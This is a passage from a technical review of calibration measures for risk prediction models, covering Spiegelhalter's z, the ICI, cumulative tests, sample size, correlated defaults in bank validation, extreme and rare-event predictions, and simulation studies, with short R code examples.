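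Correcting the ICI helps less when a model is clearly miscalibrated. With loess, Global Inversion reduced the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the average distance between the estimated and true ICI barely changed, from 0.0127 to 0.0124. With a GAM, that distance rose from 0.0109 to 0.0120. Correction makes the estimates less biased but more variable, so it is most useful when the raw ICI is close to its floor or when the analyst compares groups of different sizes. Group size matters because a group a tenth the size of another has a floor about three times as high.

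Machine learning researchers have worked on the same bias in the ECE. Kumar and colleagues estimated it by simulation for binned predictions, and the plug-in method extends their idea to smooth curves. Berta and colleagues recently used cross-validation to make chance errors cancel. They used part of the data to predict whether each prediction was too high or too low, then averaged the gaps in the rest, counting a gap as positive if it was in the predicted direction and negative otherwise. The method does not extend to E50 and E90, and its result can depend on how many parts the analyst splits the data into.

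### How many people a validation study needs

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) illustrate how unstable a calibration curve can be. They took a model that predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed it was perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. The curves ranged from about 0 to 0.3 for predictions below 0.05, and from about 0.6 to 1 at a prediction of 0.9.

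Common rules of thumb are at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating the AUROC and the calibration slope, and at least 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues regard these as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) likewise found simulation-based calculations more reliable than rules of thumb in *External validation of clinical prediction models*.

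Riley and colleagues instead choose the width of the 95% confidence interval for each measure, calculate the sample size each one needs, and take the largest. For the covid-19 model, an AUROC interval 0.1 wide needed 347 patients, the target interval for the ratio of observed to expected events needed 423, and a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide needed 949, which became the minimum. A population with more similar risks would need more patients, because a slope is harder to estimate when the predictions are close together.

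As a check, they simulate 100 or 200 validation studies of the chosen size from a calibrated model and plot all the smoothed curves together. The table shows how far apart the curves were over most of the covid-19 model's range of predictions.

| Patients | Events | Spread of the observed frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
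| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

They judged 949 patients sufficient because more than doubling the sample narrowed the spread only slightly. At a minimum, the curves should agree closely around the thresholds doctors use to make decisions.

These calculations do not target the ICI, which can need far more data. By the rough formula above, loess would give a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model an ICI of about 0.02 with 949 patients. Lowering this floor to 0.005 would take about 20,000 patients. An analyst can estimate the floor more exactly by computing the ICI in each simulated study used to check the curves and averaging the results.

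The calculations also assume that the analyst knows in advance how well the model will perform. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumed values with probability distributions based on earlier studies. The analyst can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval, rather than one that makes the interval narrow enough on average. In the paper's covid-19 example, deciding whether the model was useful for treatment took considerably fewer patients than estimating its calibration precisely.

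A larger validation sample does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from developing the model on a limited sample. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separated the uncertainty due to the development sample from that due to the validation sample in the GUSTO-I data. They developed a model on 1,231 patients from one region and validated it on 1,717 from another. Its ICI was 0.018, with a conventional interval of 0.009 to 0.027 that treats the model as fixed. The interval widened to 0.002 to 0.034 when they allowed for the different models that other development samples might have produced. The development sample accounted for 68% of the total variance of the ICI, but only 12% of the variance of the Brier score. The conventional interval is the one needed by a hospital that will use the published model unchanged, while the wider one matters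 to a committee that expects the developers to refit it.

### A cumulative test without smoothing

The cumulative method, which the previous section introduced, avoids the choice of smoother altogether. With people in order of prediction, dividing the running total of the gaps after the first *i* people by the sample size gives

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i}(y_j-p_j), \qquad C^* = \max_i |C_i|, \qquad S^* = \frac{n\,C^*}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

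*C\** measures the size of the miscalibration, much as the ICI does. In a very large sample it cannot exceed the ICI, because it is based on a running total in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *S\** is the matching test statistic. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues showed in 2022 that, if the model is calibrated, *S\** has approximately the same distribution in large samples as the greatest distance from 0 that a standard random walk reaches.

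In the running example, the cumulative total after each of the four groups is 4, 10, 10 and 7 events. *C\** is therefore 0.010, below the ICI of 0.013. *S\** is 10/11.5, or 0.87, with a p-value of about 0.75. With 10,000 people and the same event frequencies, *C\** would still be 0.010, but *S\** would be 2.74, above the 5% critical value of about 2.24. Like z, *S\** grows with √*n*.

The test of Sadatsafavi and Petkau gains power by using the final total as well. Let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the running total divided by √Σ*p*(1 − *p*), and let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the share of Σ*p*(1 − *p*) that the first *i* people contribute. The test combines the final value, *S<sub>n</sub>*, with

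$$B^* = \max_i |S_i - t_i S_n|$$

Subtracting *t<sub>i</sub>S<sub>n</sub>* forces the path to end at 0. A random walk constrained this way is a Brownian bridge, which gives the bridge test its name.

One simulation study used 10,000 calibrated samples for each of several sample sizes and event rates. In the smallest samples, Spiegelhalter's test rejected calibration too rarely. Its rejection rate at the 5% level was acceptable once Σ*p*(1 − *p*) reached about 30, which corresponded to 40 events at an average risk of 0.155 and 72 at an average risk of 0.5. For smaller samples, the analyst can simulate outcomes from the predictions and compare the observed statistics with the simulated ones.

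They also compared the power of the bridge test with that of a joint test of the calibration intercept and slope, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and the test based on *S\**, in samples of 100, 250 and 1,000. When the errors formed a straight line on the log-odds scale, the intercept-and-slope test was the most powerful, as expected from theory, and the bridge test usually came second. When the errors were curved, the intercept-and-slope test could have low power. If only the average level of risk was wrong, the bridge test lost its advantage over the *S\** test, because the shape of the path then added no information.

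*C\** is calculated without smoothing, but it is still biased upward. Even for a perfect model, the random walk strays from 0, so *C\** is positive. Its expected value for such a model is about 1.25√Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, whatever choices the analyst makes. For the model that Sadatsafavi and Petkau developed on 17,796 heart-attack patients, *C\** was 0.0020 in the validation sample, close to the 0.0019 expected for a perfect model. For the model they developed on 500 patients, it was 0.0042.

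### When outcomes depend on one another

The results so far assume that outcomes are independent. If outcomes share a cause that the model omits, z is far from 0 too often, even when the model is calibrated overall.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.20 for 1,000 patients, 50 from each of 20 hospitals. The hospitals' actual risks average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.057, so the outcomes of two patients in the same hospital have a correlation of 0.02. For groups of *m* people with the same prediction and a correlation of ρ, the variance of z's numerator is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the value given by the formula. Here this factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, so z has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the test rejects calibration 16% of the time instead of 5%.

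Collecting more patients from the same hospitals makes the error in the z-statistic's variance worse. With 500 patients from each hospital, the variance is 11 times the value the test assumes, and the test rejects 55% of the time. A better estimate of the variance comes from adding up the weighted gaps between outcomes and predictions within each hospital and measuring how much these totals vary between hospitals.

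Bank loans are a harder case because a recession affects all borrowers at once. Under the Basel II capital rules of 2004, banks that estimate their own probabilities of default must regularly compare them with actual default rates. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) describes Spiegelhalter's test as one way to do this. Spiegelhalter's test uses each borrower's own estimated probability, whereas other common tests need one average probability for all borrowers with the same rating. Like those tests, it assumes that defaults are independent.

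Tasche gives an example in which a bank forecasts a default probability of 1% for 1,000 borrowers and 19 default. If defaults are independent, the probability of 19 or more is 0.7%, and the forecast looks too optimistic. Spiegelhalter's z would be 2.86 (9/√9.9). If shared economic conditions instead give the borrowers' financial health a correlation of 5%, the probability of 19 or more defaults rises to 11.1%, and the forecast is no longer implausible.

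A 5% correlation in financial health implies a correlation of only about 0.004 between two borrowers' defaults. But each borrower has this correlation with 999 others, which makes the variance of the number of defaults about five times as large as if defaults were independent. Dividing z by the square root of five gives about 1.3. Nearly all default probabilities are far below 0.5, so their weights in z have the same sign and a recession's effects add up instead of cancelling.

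Whether it is reasonable to assume independence depends on how the bank makes its estimates. Tasche distinguishes point-in-time estimates, which use current information such as unemployment or economic growth, from through-the-cycle estimates, which average over good and bad years. If a point-in-time model captures most of the effect of the economy, the remaining variation between borrowers may be nearly independent, and Spiegelhalter's test may be valid. Through-the-cycle estimates are by design too low in a recession, so the usual test will tend to reject them during one.

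For through-the-cycle estimates, Tasche suggests comparing the forecast with default rates from several years and using the variation between years to estimate the standard deviation of those rates. Ten years of data on 1,000 loans then count as ten observations. When only one year of data is available, *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) uses a model of correlated defaults like the one behind Basel II to calculate how many defaults would be surprising.

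Blöchlinger (2012), in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, derived tests that allow for dependent defaults and showed on real data that ignoring the correlation between defaults can lead a bank to reject predictions that perform well. The paper lists Spiegelhalter's test among those whose true type I error rate can differ from the stated one when defaults are correlated.

Defaults can also depend on one another across years. A European Banking Authority staff paper, *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), corrects the binomial test for both kinds of dependence and applies the corrected test to data the authority collected between 2017 and 2024. Because banks test their models repeatedly, the paper checks for persistent miscalibration.

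## Predictions near 0 and 1

Most default probabilities and many disease risks are close to 0. For such predictions, the p-value for z can be badly wrong, and the ICI can look tiny even when there are large errors. The arithmetic is the same near 1, with events and non-events exchanged, so most examples below use low risks.

### A few surprising outcomes

A person with a prediction of 0.001 adds about 1 to the numerator of z if the event happens and about −0.001 if it does not. Either way, the person adds about 0.001 to the variance. A person with a prediction of 0.15 adds about 60 times as much, 0.0625, which is close to the largest amount possible. So if nearly everyone has a prediction near 0, the denominator of z is small and a few events can determine the result.

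Suppose 1,000 people each have a prediction of 0.001. One event is expected, and the standard deviation of the numerator is also about 1, so each further event raises z by 1. If 5 people have the event, z is 4.0, and the normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.00006. But if the predictions are right, the number of events follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 5 or more is about 0.004, nearly 60 times as high. (No result can be four events below an expected total of one, so this is the two-sided chance as well.)

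| Events | z | p-value from the normal distribution | Exact chance of at least this many events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.004 |

A test at the 5% level rejects when there are 3 or more events, so its type I error rate here is 8%. The approximation gets worse further into the tail, so a p-value of 0.00006 overstates the evidence against these predictions, though that evidence is still strong. The ICI, with the overall event frequency as the calibration curve, is only 0.004.

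The test is also lopsided, because it can never show that these predictions are too high. The lowest possible z is −1.0, which occurs when there are no events, as happens in 37% of calibrated samples. When all the predictions are very low, the minimum of z is roughly minus the square root of the expected number of events, so z can fall below −1.96 only when about four or more events are expected.

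Extreme predictions do not harm the test if the rest of the sample contributes enough variance. The test had a type I error rate of 4.9% in the simulation in calzone's documentation, which drew predictions from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. About 13% of predictions from this distribution are below 0.01 or above 0.99, but the numerator's variance for 1,000 people is still about 31, compared with 1 for the 1,000 people with a prediction of 0.001.

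In a mixed sample, z can increase too little after a single extreme error. If we add one person to the running example who has a prediction of 0.0001 and has the event, z rises only from 1.45 to 1.61, even though under a calibrated model only 1 in 10,000 such people would have the event.

The Osius-Rojek test has the opposite fault. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* includes a version of it for validation samples, which adds up (*y* − *p*)²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) and standardises the total. Rewriting (*y* − *p*)² as in the derivation of z shows that the two statistics differ only in the weight they give to *y* − *p*, which is (1 − 2*p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for Osius-Rojek and 1 − 2*p* for Spiegelhalter. Adding the same person raises the Osius-Rojek statistic from 1.25 to 76, and a statistic that one person can change that much does not follow a normal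 distribution.

### Simulating the outcomes

The remedy for a doubtful normal approximation is to simulate outcomes from the predictions. The analyst draws a 0 or 1 for each person with the predicted probability, computes z, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated z-values at least as far from 0 as the observed one. In R, with `y` for the outcomes and `p` for the predictions:

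```
zstat <- function(y, p)
  sum((y - p)*(1 - 2*p)) / sqrt(sum((1 - 2*p)^2 * p*(1 - p)))
z0  <- zstat(y, p)
sim <- replicate(9999, zstat(rbinom(length(p), 1, p), p))
(1 + sum(abs(sim) >= abs(z0) - 1e-9)) / 10000
```

If the predictions are calibrated, the observed outcomes are one more draw from the same process, so their rank among the simulated ones is random and the test is valid at any sample size. The 1 in the last line counts the observed sample among the draws. The `1e-9` keeps rounding error from breaking ties, since with few events many simulated samples have exactly the same z as the observed one. For the 1,000 people with 5 events, the p-value will be close to 0.004.

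The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* used 99 draws for one of its tests, which makes the minimum 0.01, while 9,999 draws allow 0.0001. The study also drew outcomes from each model's own predictions to check whether the standard reference distributions were accurate. Across 11 tests, including Spiegelhalter's, and three neural networks, the overall rejection rates were between 4.5% and 5.9%. Each main validation sample had at least 100 expected events, so simulation is mostly useful when there are fewer.

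The same draws give a reference distribution for the ICI. In the example, an ICI of 0.004 or more requires at least 5 events, so its probability is also about 0.004 if the predictions are calibrated. The draws can also be used for the weighted z of Zhu and colleagues, which has the same weakness when few events are expected.

The code draws independent outcomes, so the test will still reject too often if patients share hospitals or borrowers share a recession. The code also treats the predictions as fixed. The bootstrap tests that Ebrahim and El-Kotory review simulate outcomes from a fitted model in much the same way, but testing z on a development sample would require refitting the model to every simulated set of outcomes.

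### Predictions of exactly 0 or 1

A prediction of 0 means the event cannot happen, and a prediction of 1 means it must. Random forests often make such predictions. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) explains that each tree in a classification forest votes for one of the two outcomes and the prediction is the share of trees that vote for the event, so it is exactly 0 or 1 whenever the trees are unanimous. A regression forest instead averages the event frequencies in the trees' final branches and should be better calibrated, according to the paper. It can still predict 0 if every branch a patient falls into contains no events. The forest in Austin and Steyerberg's heart-attack study predicted a risk of 0 for some patients.

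A forest's prediction can be wrong even when all its trees agree. *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) estimated how often cases were truly "active" at each level of a forest's output. The estimates ranged from 0.14% to 92.9%, so even the highest outputs were wrong at least 7% of the time.

A prediction of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the variance in z, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0. It adds 0 to the numerator if the outcome agrees with it and 1 if it does not. Suppose the running example also had 100 people with a prediction of 0, three of whom had the event. Those three events prove the predictions wrong, because a prediction of 0 means the event cannot happen. But z is only (9 + 3)/6.20 = 1.94, which is not significant at the 5% level. Simulation does not help, because it compares the same 1.94 with the same reference distribution. An analyst should count the events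 among people with a prediction of 0 and the non-events among people with a prediction of 1. Any count above zero disproves z's null hypothesis, and the size of the count shows how serious the miscalibration is.

The log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the calibration intercept, the calibration slope and any smoother on the log-odds scale fail when a predicted risk is exactly 0 or 1. `val.prob` in Harrell's rms package leaves people with these predictions out of the intercept and slope, with a warning, but keeps them in z and in the smooth curve, so its output can describe two different samples. The R code of *validate logistic* deletes them before calculating anything, so the ratio of observed to expected events also excludes them. Deletion is the worst option when these predictions are wrong, because it removes the model's most confident mistakes.

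The usual alternative is clipping, which replaces 0 with a very small number and 1 with a number just below 1. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* clips at 10⁻⁶, and some software uses 10⁻⁸. The log odds are about −13.8 at the first limit and −18.4 at the second. Suppose 100 people have a prediction of 0 and three have the event, while another 100 have a prediction of 0.5 and 50 have the event. Spiegelhalter's z-statistic is then about 300 with clipping at 10⁻⁶ and about 3,000 with clipping at 10⁻⁸.

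| Value replacing 0 | Its log odds | Calibration slope | z | ICI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.50 | 9.2 | 0.015 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | 0.25 | 300 | 0.015 |
| 10⁻⁸ | −18.4 | 0.19 | 3,000 | 0.015 |

The choice of constant barely changes the ICI, computed here from the group frequencies, but it largely determines the slope. It also largely determines z, because the people with a prediction of 0.5 contribute nothing to z. In the enlarged running example, where the variance comes from other people, z is 1.94 with either of the two smaller constants. A forest of 500 voting trees cannot give any prediction between 0 and 0.002, so clipping at 10⁻⁶ also implies far more precision than the forest has.

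Smoothing on the probability scale avoids the problem, since 0 is then simply a value close to 0.001. This scale suits loess, but it makes correct models look miscalibrated if the smoother is a logistic spline. Rhodes found that the size of this apparent miscalibration depends on the strength of the nonlinearity or interaction in the data.

When some predictions are exactly 0 or 1, loess on the raw probabilities is the simplest choice. An analyst who prefers a spline or a GAM can clip the predictions, state the constant, and check that a second constant gives nearly the same ICI. If many predictions are 0, an outer knot of the spline may fall on the clipped value, and the curve between that value and the next predictions is then mostly interpolation. Reporting how many predictions are affected also helps. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*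 counted those within 10⁻⁶ of 0 or 1 and labelled a fit degenerate if there were more than 100 in the validation sample.

### Thin tails

Extreme predictions are often rare as well, and the ICI gives each person equal weight. Suppose 980 people have a prediction of 0.05 and 49 of them have the event, as expected. Another 20 have a prediction of 0.9, and 8 have the event instead of 18. The ICI is 20 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.010, and E50 and E90 are 0, but Emax is 0.50.

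The z-statistic does not detect the error either. The 20 people add −10 × (−0.8) = 8 to the numerator, but the other 980 supply 97% of its variance, so z is 8/6.23 = 1.28. For the 20 people alone, z would be 7.5, and the exact chance of 8 or fewer events if their predicted risks were correct is about 1 in 17 million. Both measures dilute this decisive evidence of miscalibration by pooling the 20 people with the other 980.

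Whether that is a fault depends on how the model is used. Austin and Steyerberg argue that poor calibration in a sparse region should not disqualify a model that is excellent for the large majority. That is reasonable if the predictions are used to plan capacity, where 10 events too many among 1,000 people may not matter. But if doctors use the model to operate on anyone whose risk is at least 0.5, they will operate on exactly these 20 people. The event rate among them is 0.4, so under the doctors' own rule none of them should have surgery, even though the ICI is only 0.010.

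If 1,960 people instead of 980 had a predicted risk of 0.05, the ICI would fall to 0.005, even though the predictions for the other 20 people would be just as wrong.

Emax does detect the error, and the curve is easy to estimate in this example because all 20 people have the same prediction. Their event frequency of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.64, which is well below 0.9. In real data the 20 predictions would be scattered between, say, 0.4 and 0.9, and estimating the curve at any one point would require data from people with other predictions.

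To estimate the curve at 0.9, loess uses the 75% of people with the nearest predictions, however far away those are. If the farthest of them has a prediction of 0.03, someone with a prediction of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.011. But 300 such people count as much as about three people at 0.9, and because they are so far away, they strongly influence the shape of the fitted quadratic. The curve in the tail therefore depends on a few outcomes and on a quadratic that also has to fit the low-risk patients. The curve can also go below 0 or above 1, as the `lowess` curve did in the worked example for *pmcalibration*. This inflates the gap between predicted and estimated risk, so it is sensible to cut the curve off at 0 and 1 before computing Emax.

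A restricted cubic spline in a logistic regression has a different weakness. It must be a straight line beyond each outermost knot, and analysts usually place these knots near the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predictions. The few people with predictions beyond them have some influence on the line's slope, but the line cannot curve to fit them. Uncertainty grows quickly with distance from the knot. In the *pmcalibration* example, the 95% interval for the curve runs from 0.058 to 0.131 at a prediction of 0.053 and from 0.056 to 0.187 at 0.025. It is wider still at the lowest prediction, where Emax occurs.

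Two smoothers can therefore give similar estimates for nearly everyone but different values of Emax, as they did in the heart-attack study. A large Emax is best treated as a reason to examine the tail, where the analyst can count the people and compare observed with expected events without a smoother.

`val.prob` can also leave sparse tails out of a plot. When the analyst supplies a grouping variable, its `nmin` option limits the plotted curve to a range of predictions with at least `nmin` people below it and at least `nmin` above it. Eavg still uses the whole curve.

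### Rare outcomes

When an event is rare, nearly all the predictions are close to 0, so the ICI is small almost by definition. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023) validated OxMIS, a tool developed on Swedish data that estimates the risk of suicide within 12 months from 17 characteristics. In the Finnish cohort, 1,475 people (1.1%) died by suicide within a year. The AUROC was 0.70, the ICI 0.002, E90 0.002 and Emax 0.114.

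An average error of 0.2 percentage points is nearly a fifth of the average risk. For comparison, a model that gave everyone in the cohort a risk of 0 would have an ICI of 0.011, and if a perfectly calibrated model's predictions were all halved, its ICI would be 0.005. An ICI of 0.005 would look excellent for a heart-attack model, but here it could come from a model that predicts only half as many suicides as occur.

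OxMIS did much better than that, but its ICI of 0.002 is still probably not just chance. By the rough formula in the previous section, a perfectly calibrated model smoothed with loess would have an average ICI of about 0.0005 in a sample this large. If most of the errors were in the same direction, an ICI of 0.002 would mean about 270 too many or too few predicted deaths, or about seven standard deviations, and z would easily reject calibration.

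The large Emax came from the 1,780 people (1.3% of the cohort) whose predicted risk was above 5%. The model overestimated their risk by up to 11.4 percentage points. Even if the error were that large for all of them, they would add only 0.0015 to the ICI, and E90 ignores the largest tenth of errors. The OxMIS website already caps its estimates at 5%, so Sariaslan and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same cap. Emax fell to 0.005, while the ICI and E90 were unchanged to three decimal places. The cap is reasonable because the tool's estimates above 5% were unreliable, though it removes any ranking among the people at highest risk.

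They describe the calibration with the cap as excellent. It is excellent on the absolute scale, but whether it is good enough for a decision depends on the threshold. At a cut-off of 1%, which they used only for research, about 30% of the cohort counted as high risk. Of these, 2.1% died by suicide, against 0.6% of the rest. An error of 0.2 percentage points is small next to that difference, but near the cut-off it is a fifth of the predicted risk and could move many people from one group to the other.

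A study can allow for rare outcomes by scaling its calibration standard to the event rate. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* counted a model as moderately calibrated only if its true ICI was at most 0.015 and it met other conditions. For outcomes with a 3% event rate, it multiplied this limit by 0.3, giving 0.0045, on the grounds that an absolute limit is easy to meet when the average risk is 0.03. It scaled the margin for calling two models equivalent in the same way, from 0.01 to 0.003.

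Scaling the margin changed the conclusion about TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data. With 3,000 development patients and a 3% event rate, its true ICI was 0.0036 to 0.0043 higher than that of a penalised logistic regression. The two would have counted as equivalent under the unscaled margin, even though the network's average prediction was 0.0062 to 0.0067 below the true average of 0.03, an underestimate of more than a fifth.

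The likely cause is a default setting that divides the log odds by 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme. It turns a risk of 0.03 into 0.021 and a risk of 0.01 into 0.006. For rare events, a change that looks slight on the log-odds scale lowers the predicted risk by about a third or more, though the absolute errors are under one percentage point.

Dividing the ICI by the event rate gives a rough relative measure, about 0.19 for OxMIS. Harrell's `val.prob` reports another when the analyst supplies a grouping variable. It takes the absolute difference in log odds between each prediction and the calibration curve, finds the median, and converts it to an odds ratio. For the 1,000 people with a prediction of 0.001, of whom 5 had the event, this ratio is 5.0 if the group frequency is used as the curve, while the ICI is 0.004. For the halved predictions in the running example, the ratio is 2.5.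 The calculation leaves out predictions of exactly 0 or 1 and any point where the curve reaches or crosses those limits.

Relative measures have the opposite bias to the ICI. Confusing a risk of 0.0001 with one of 0.0005 also gives an odds ratio of 5, but it will rarely change what anyone does. The ratio is also very noisy when few events are expected. If 1,000 people each have a predicted risk of 0.001, observing 2 events instead of 1 would double the ratio.

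For rare outcomes it is therefore often more useful to compute the ICI within strata of predicted risk, with boundaries at the thresholds that matter, which for OxMIS could be 1% and 5%. An error of 0.002 can then be compared with risks of a similar size, and the 1,780 people above 5% can be assessed separately. Each stratum needs enough events for this to work. If the true risk in the top stratum is about 5%, its observed frequency has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect an overestimate of several points. In a cohort of 1,400 people, a hundredth of the size, the same stratum would have about 18 people and, on average, one suicide.

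## Studies that compare the measures

Most studies compare z with other tests rather than with the ICI. They judge a test by its power and by whether its type I error rate matches the significance level. Power and type I error rate can both differ greatly between development and validation samples, which explains the worst published result for z.

### Comparisons on a single set of predictions

In *Beyond discrimination*, an early paper mainly of historical interest, Walsh, Sharman and Hripcsak (2017) compared methods of calibrating models that predict hospital readmission. They used measures of calibration to judge these methods but did not test the measures themselves. They argued that calibration and clinical usefulness matter as much as discrimination but that researchers discuss them less often. They also treated the threshold for intervening as a decision about utilities, costs and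 harms.

In a 2020 tutorial on calibration for clinical prediction models, Huang and colleagues deliberately decalibrated a set of predictions and found that z gave larger p-values than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Which test gives the smaller p-value depends on the errors in the predictions. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic squares the gap between observed and expected events in each group, divides it by the variance of the group's events, and adds up the results. For the 1,000 people in the running example, it is 2.15 over the four groups, with a p-value of 0.71, while z has a p-value of 0.15. For the model with 600 events instead of 500, whose errors cancel in z, the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic is 62.5 and z is 0.

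Published comparisons more typically report a pair of p-values for one model. *Age Specific Models to Capture the Change in Risk Factor Contribution*, a study of short-term stroke risk, used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test was nonsignificant in seven folds, and Spiegelhalter's z-test was nonsignificant in nine. The researchers took both results as signs of good calibration for the sample as a whole, although the model was poorly calibrated in the younger age groups.

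The Hosmer-Lemeshow result may suggest the opposite. A test with a 5% error rate would reject calibrated predictions in three or more of ten folds only about 1% of the time, and in at least one fold, as z did, 40% of the time.

However, the error rate may not have been 5%. With ten groups, software usually compares the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic with a chi-square distribution on 8 degrees of freedom, which is correct for a development sample. New data require 10 degrees of freedom, and a test that uses 8 rejects calibrated predictions about 11% of the time. At that rate, three or more rejections would occur by chance in about one such study in ten.

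The study also averaged the p-values across folds, which can hide strong evidence of miscalibration. If the predictions are calibrated, the average of ten independent p-values has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. An average of 0.2 would be more than three standard deviations below that mean, but most readers would call it nonsignificant.

### z on the development sample

Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared about 25 tests in July 2026, with 10,000 replications per scenario and samples of 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 people. To estimate the type I error rate, they fitted logistic models of the correct form in five settings, four with one predictor and one with three. To estimate power, they fitted models that left out a squared term or an interaction, each at a slight and a pronounced level. All the tests in a replication ran on the same simulated data, so differences between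 the tests do not come from different samples.

Spiegelhalter's test rejected correct models at or near 0% of the time instead of 5%. It also missed real errors in the models, and they advise against relying on it alone. They recommend five other tests:

- McCullagh's test and the Osius-Rojek test, which standardise the sum of (*y* − *p*)²/(*p*(1 − *p*));
- the le Cessie-van Houwelingen test, which smooths the gaps *y* − *p* over the predictors;
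- the Stute-Zhu test, which adds up the gaps in order of predicted risk and simulates its reference distribution;
- the GiViTI test.

McCullagh's test had more than 70% power with only 200 people when the model left out a pronounced interaction. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test controlled its type I error rate but had less power than the recommended tests. The classical Pearson and deviance tests had the opposite fault to z, rejecting correct models too often, at rates that approached 100% in the hardest settings.

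The result for z is a valid caution about development samples, but it has little bearing on validation samples. In their example code, each test runs on the outcomes used to fit the model, which is enough to explain the near-zero rate.

As the section on computing z explained, maximum likelihood fitting pulls the numerator towards zero, because the weight 1 − 2*p* is nearly a straight line in the log odds *η* (it equals −tanh(*η*/2)). Only the part of the weight that departs from such a line can contribute to the numerator, while the denominator still uses the whole weight. In a large sample, z on the development data then has a standard deviation of about

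$$\text{SD}(z) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i^2}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)^2}}$$

Here *r* is the residual from a regression of 1 − 2*p* on the model's predictors, with weights *p*(1 − *p*). In the running example this gives the same 0.17 as before. The table shows the formula's results for the four settings with one predictor.

| Distribution of the predictor | Middle half of the predictions | Approximate standard deviation of z |
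| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Chi-square, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uniform from −6 to 6 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.22 |

The test rejects a correct model only if z is at least 1.96 from zero, which is 9 to 20 of these standard deviations. We should therefore expect a rejection rate of about 0%.

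These figures come from a formula for large samples, so a simulation should check them. The following R code does so for the first row, with the `zstat` function from the simulation of outcomes above:

```
z <- replicate(2000, {
  x <- runif(500, -3, 3)
  y <- rbinom(500, 1, plogis(0.8*x))
  zstat(y, fitted(glm(y ~ x, family = binomial)))
})
sd(z); mean(abs(z) > 1.96)
```

The standard deviation should be close to 0.10 and the rejection rate close to 0.

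The results for Copas's test fit this explanation. The test uses the sum of (*y* − *p*)², which is the Brier score multiplied by the sample size, so it starts from the same quantity as z. Its rejection rate stayed close to 5% in every setting, presumably because its standard deviation accounts for the model fitting.

An analyst can make the same allowance for z by dividing its numerator by the square root of the upper sum in the formula. For a logistic model `fit` and its outcomes `y`:

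```
p <- fitted(fit); v <- p*(1 - p); w <- 1 - 2*p
r <- resid(lm(w ~ model.matrix(fit) - 1, weights = v))
sum((y - p)*w) / sqrt(sum(v*r^2))
```

The GiViTI test has a separate version for development samples. The ordinary version starts with a straight calibration line, which is always the diagonal on the data used to fit the model, so the development version starts with a curve. The usual formula for z has no separate version for development samples.

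The z-statistic keeps some power on the sample used to fit the model. In the benchmark's pronounced omission of a squared term, the true risk is U-shaped but the fitted risk can only rise. By the same kind of approximation, z averages about −1.6 with 500 people and −2.3 with 1,000. Its standard deviation on the development sample is about 0.22, so the test would reject calibration in about 5% of samples of 500 and about 90% of samples of 1,000.

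On new data from the same population, z would have the same averages but a standard deviation of about 1, and the test would reject calibration in about 36% and 62% of samples. The p-value on a development sample is therefore hard to interpret, whether it is small or large.

The birth-weight model with the omitted interactions is an example. Its p-value of 0.87 corresponds to an absolute z of 0.16. If the standard deviation of z were between 0.1 and 0.2 for this model too, dividing z by it to allow for fitting would give a p-value between about 0.1 and 0.4. That would still not be evidence of miscalibration, but it would be much less reassuring than 0.87. The model also passed all five recommended tests, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.94. The sample had 188 births, 58 of them of low weight, so these results mostly show how little any test can establish in a small sample.

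### Tests judged against the true ICI

A fairer test of z uses fixed predictions and new outcomes. Later in 2026, Ebrahim published a simulation of this kind, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. Ebrahim registered the questions, margins and rules for reaching verdicts before the main run.

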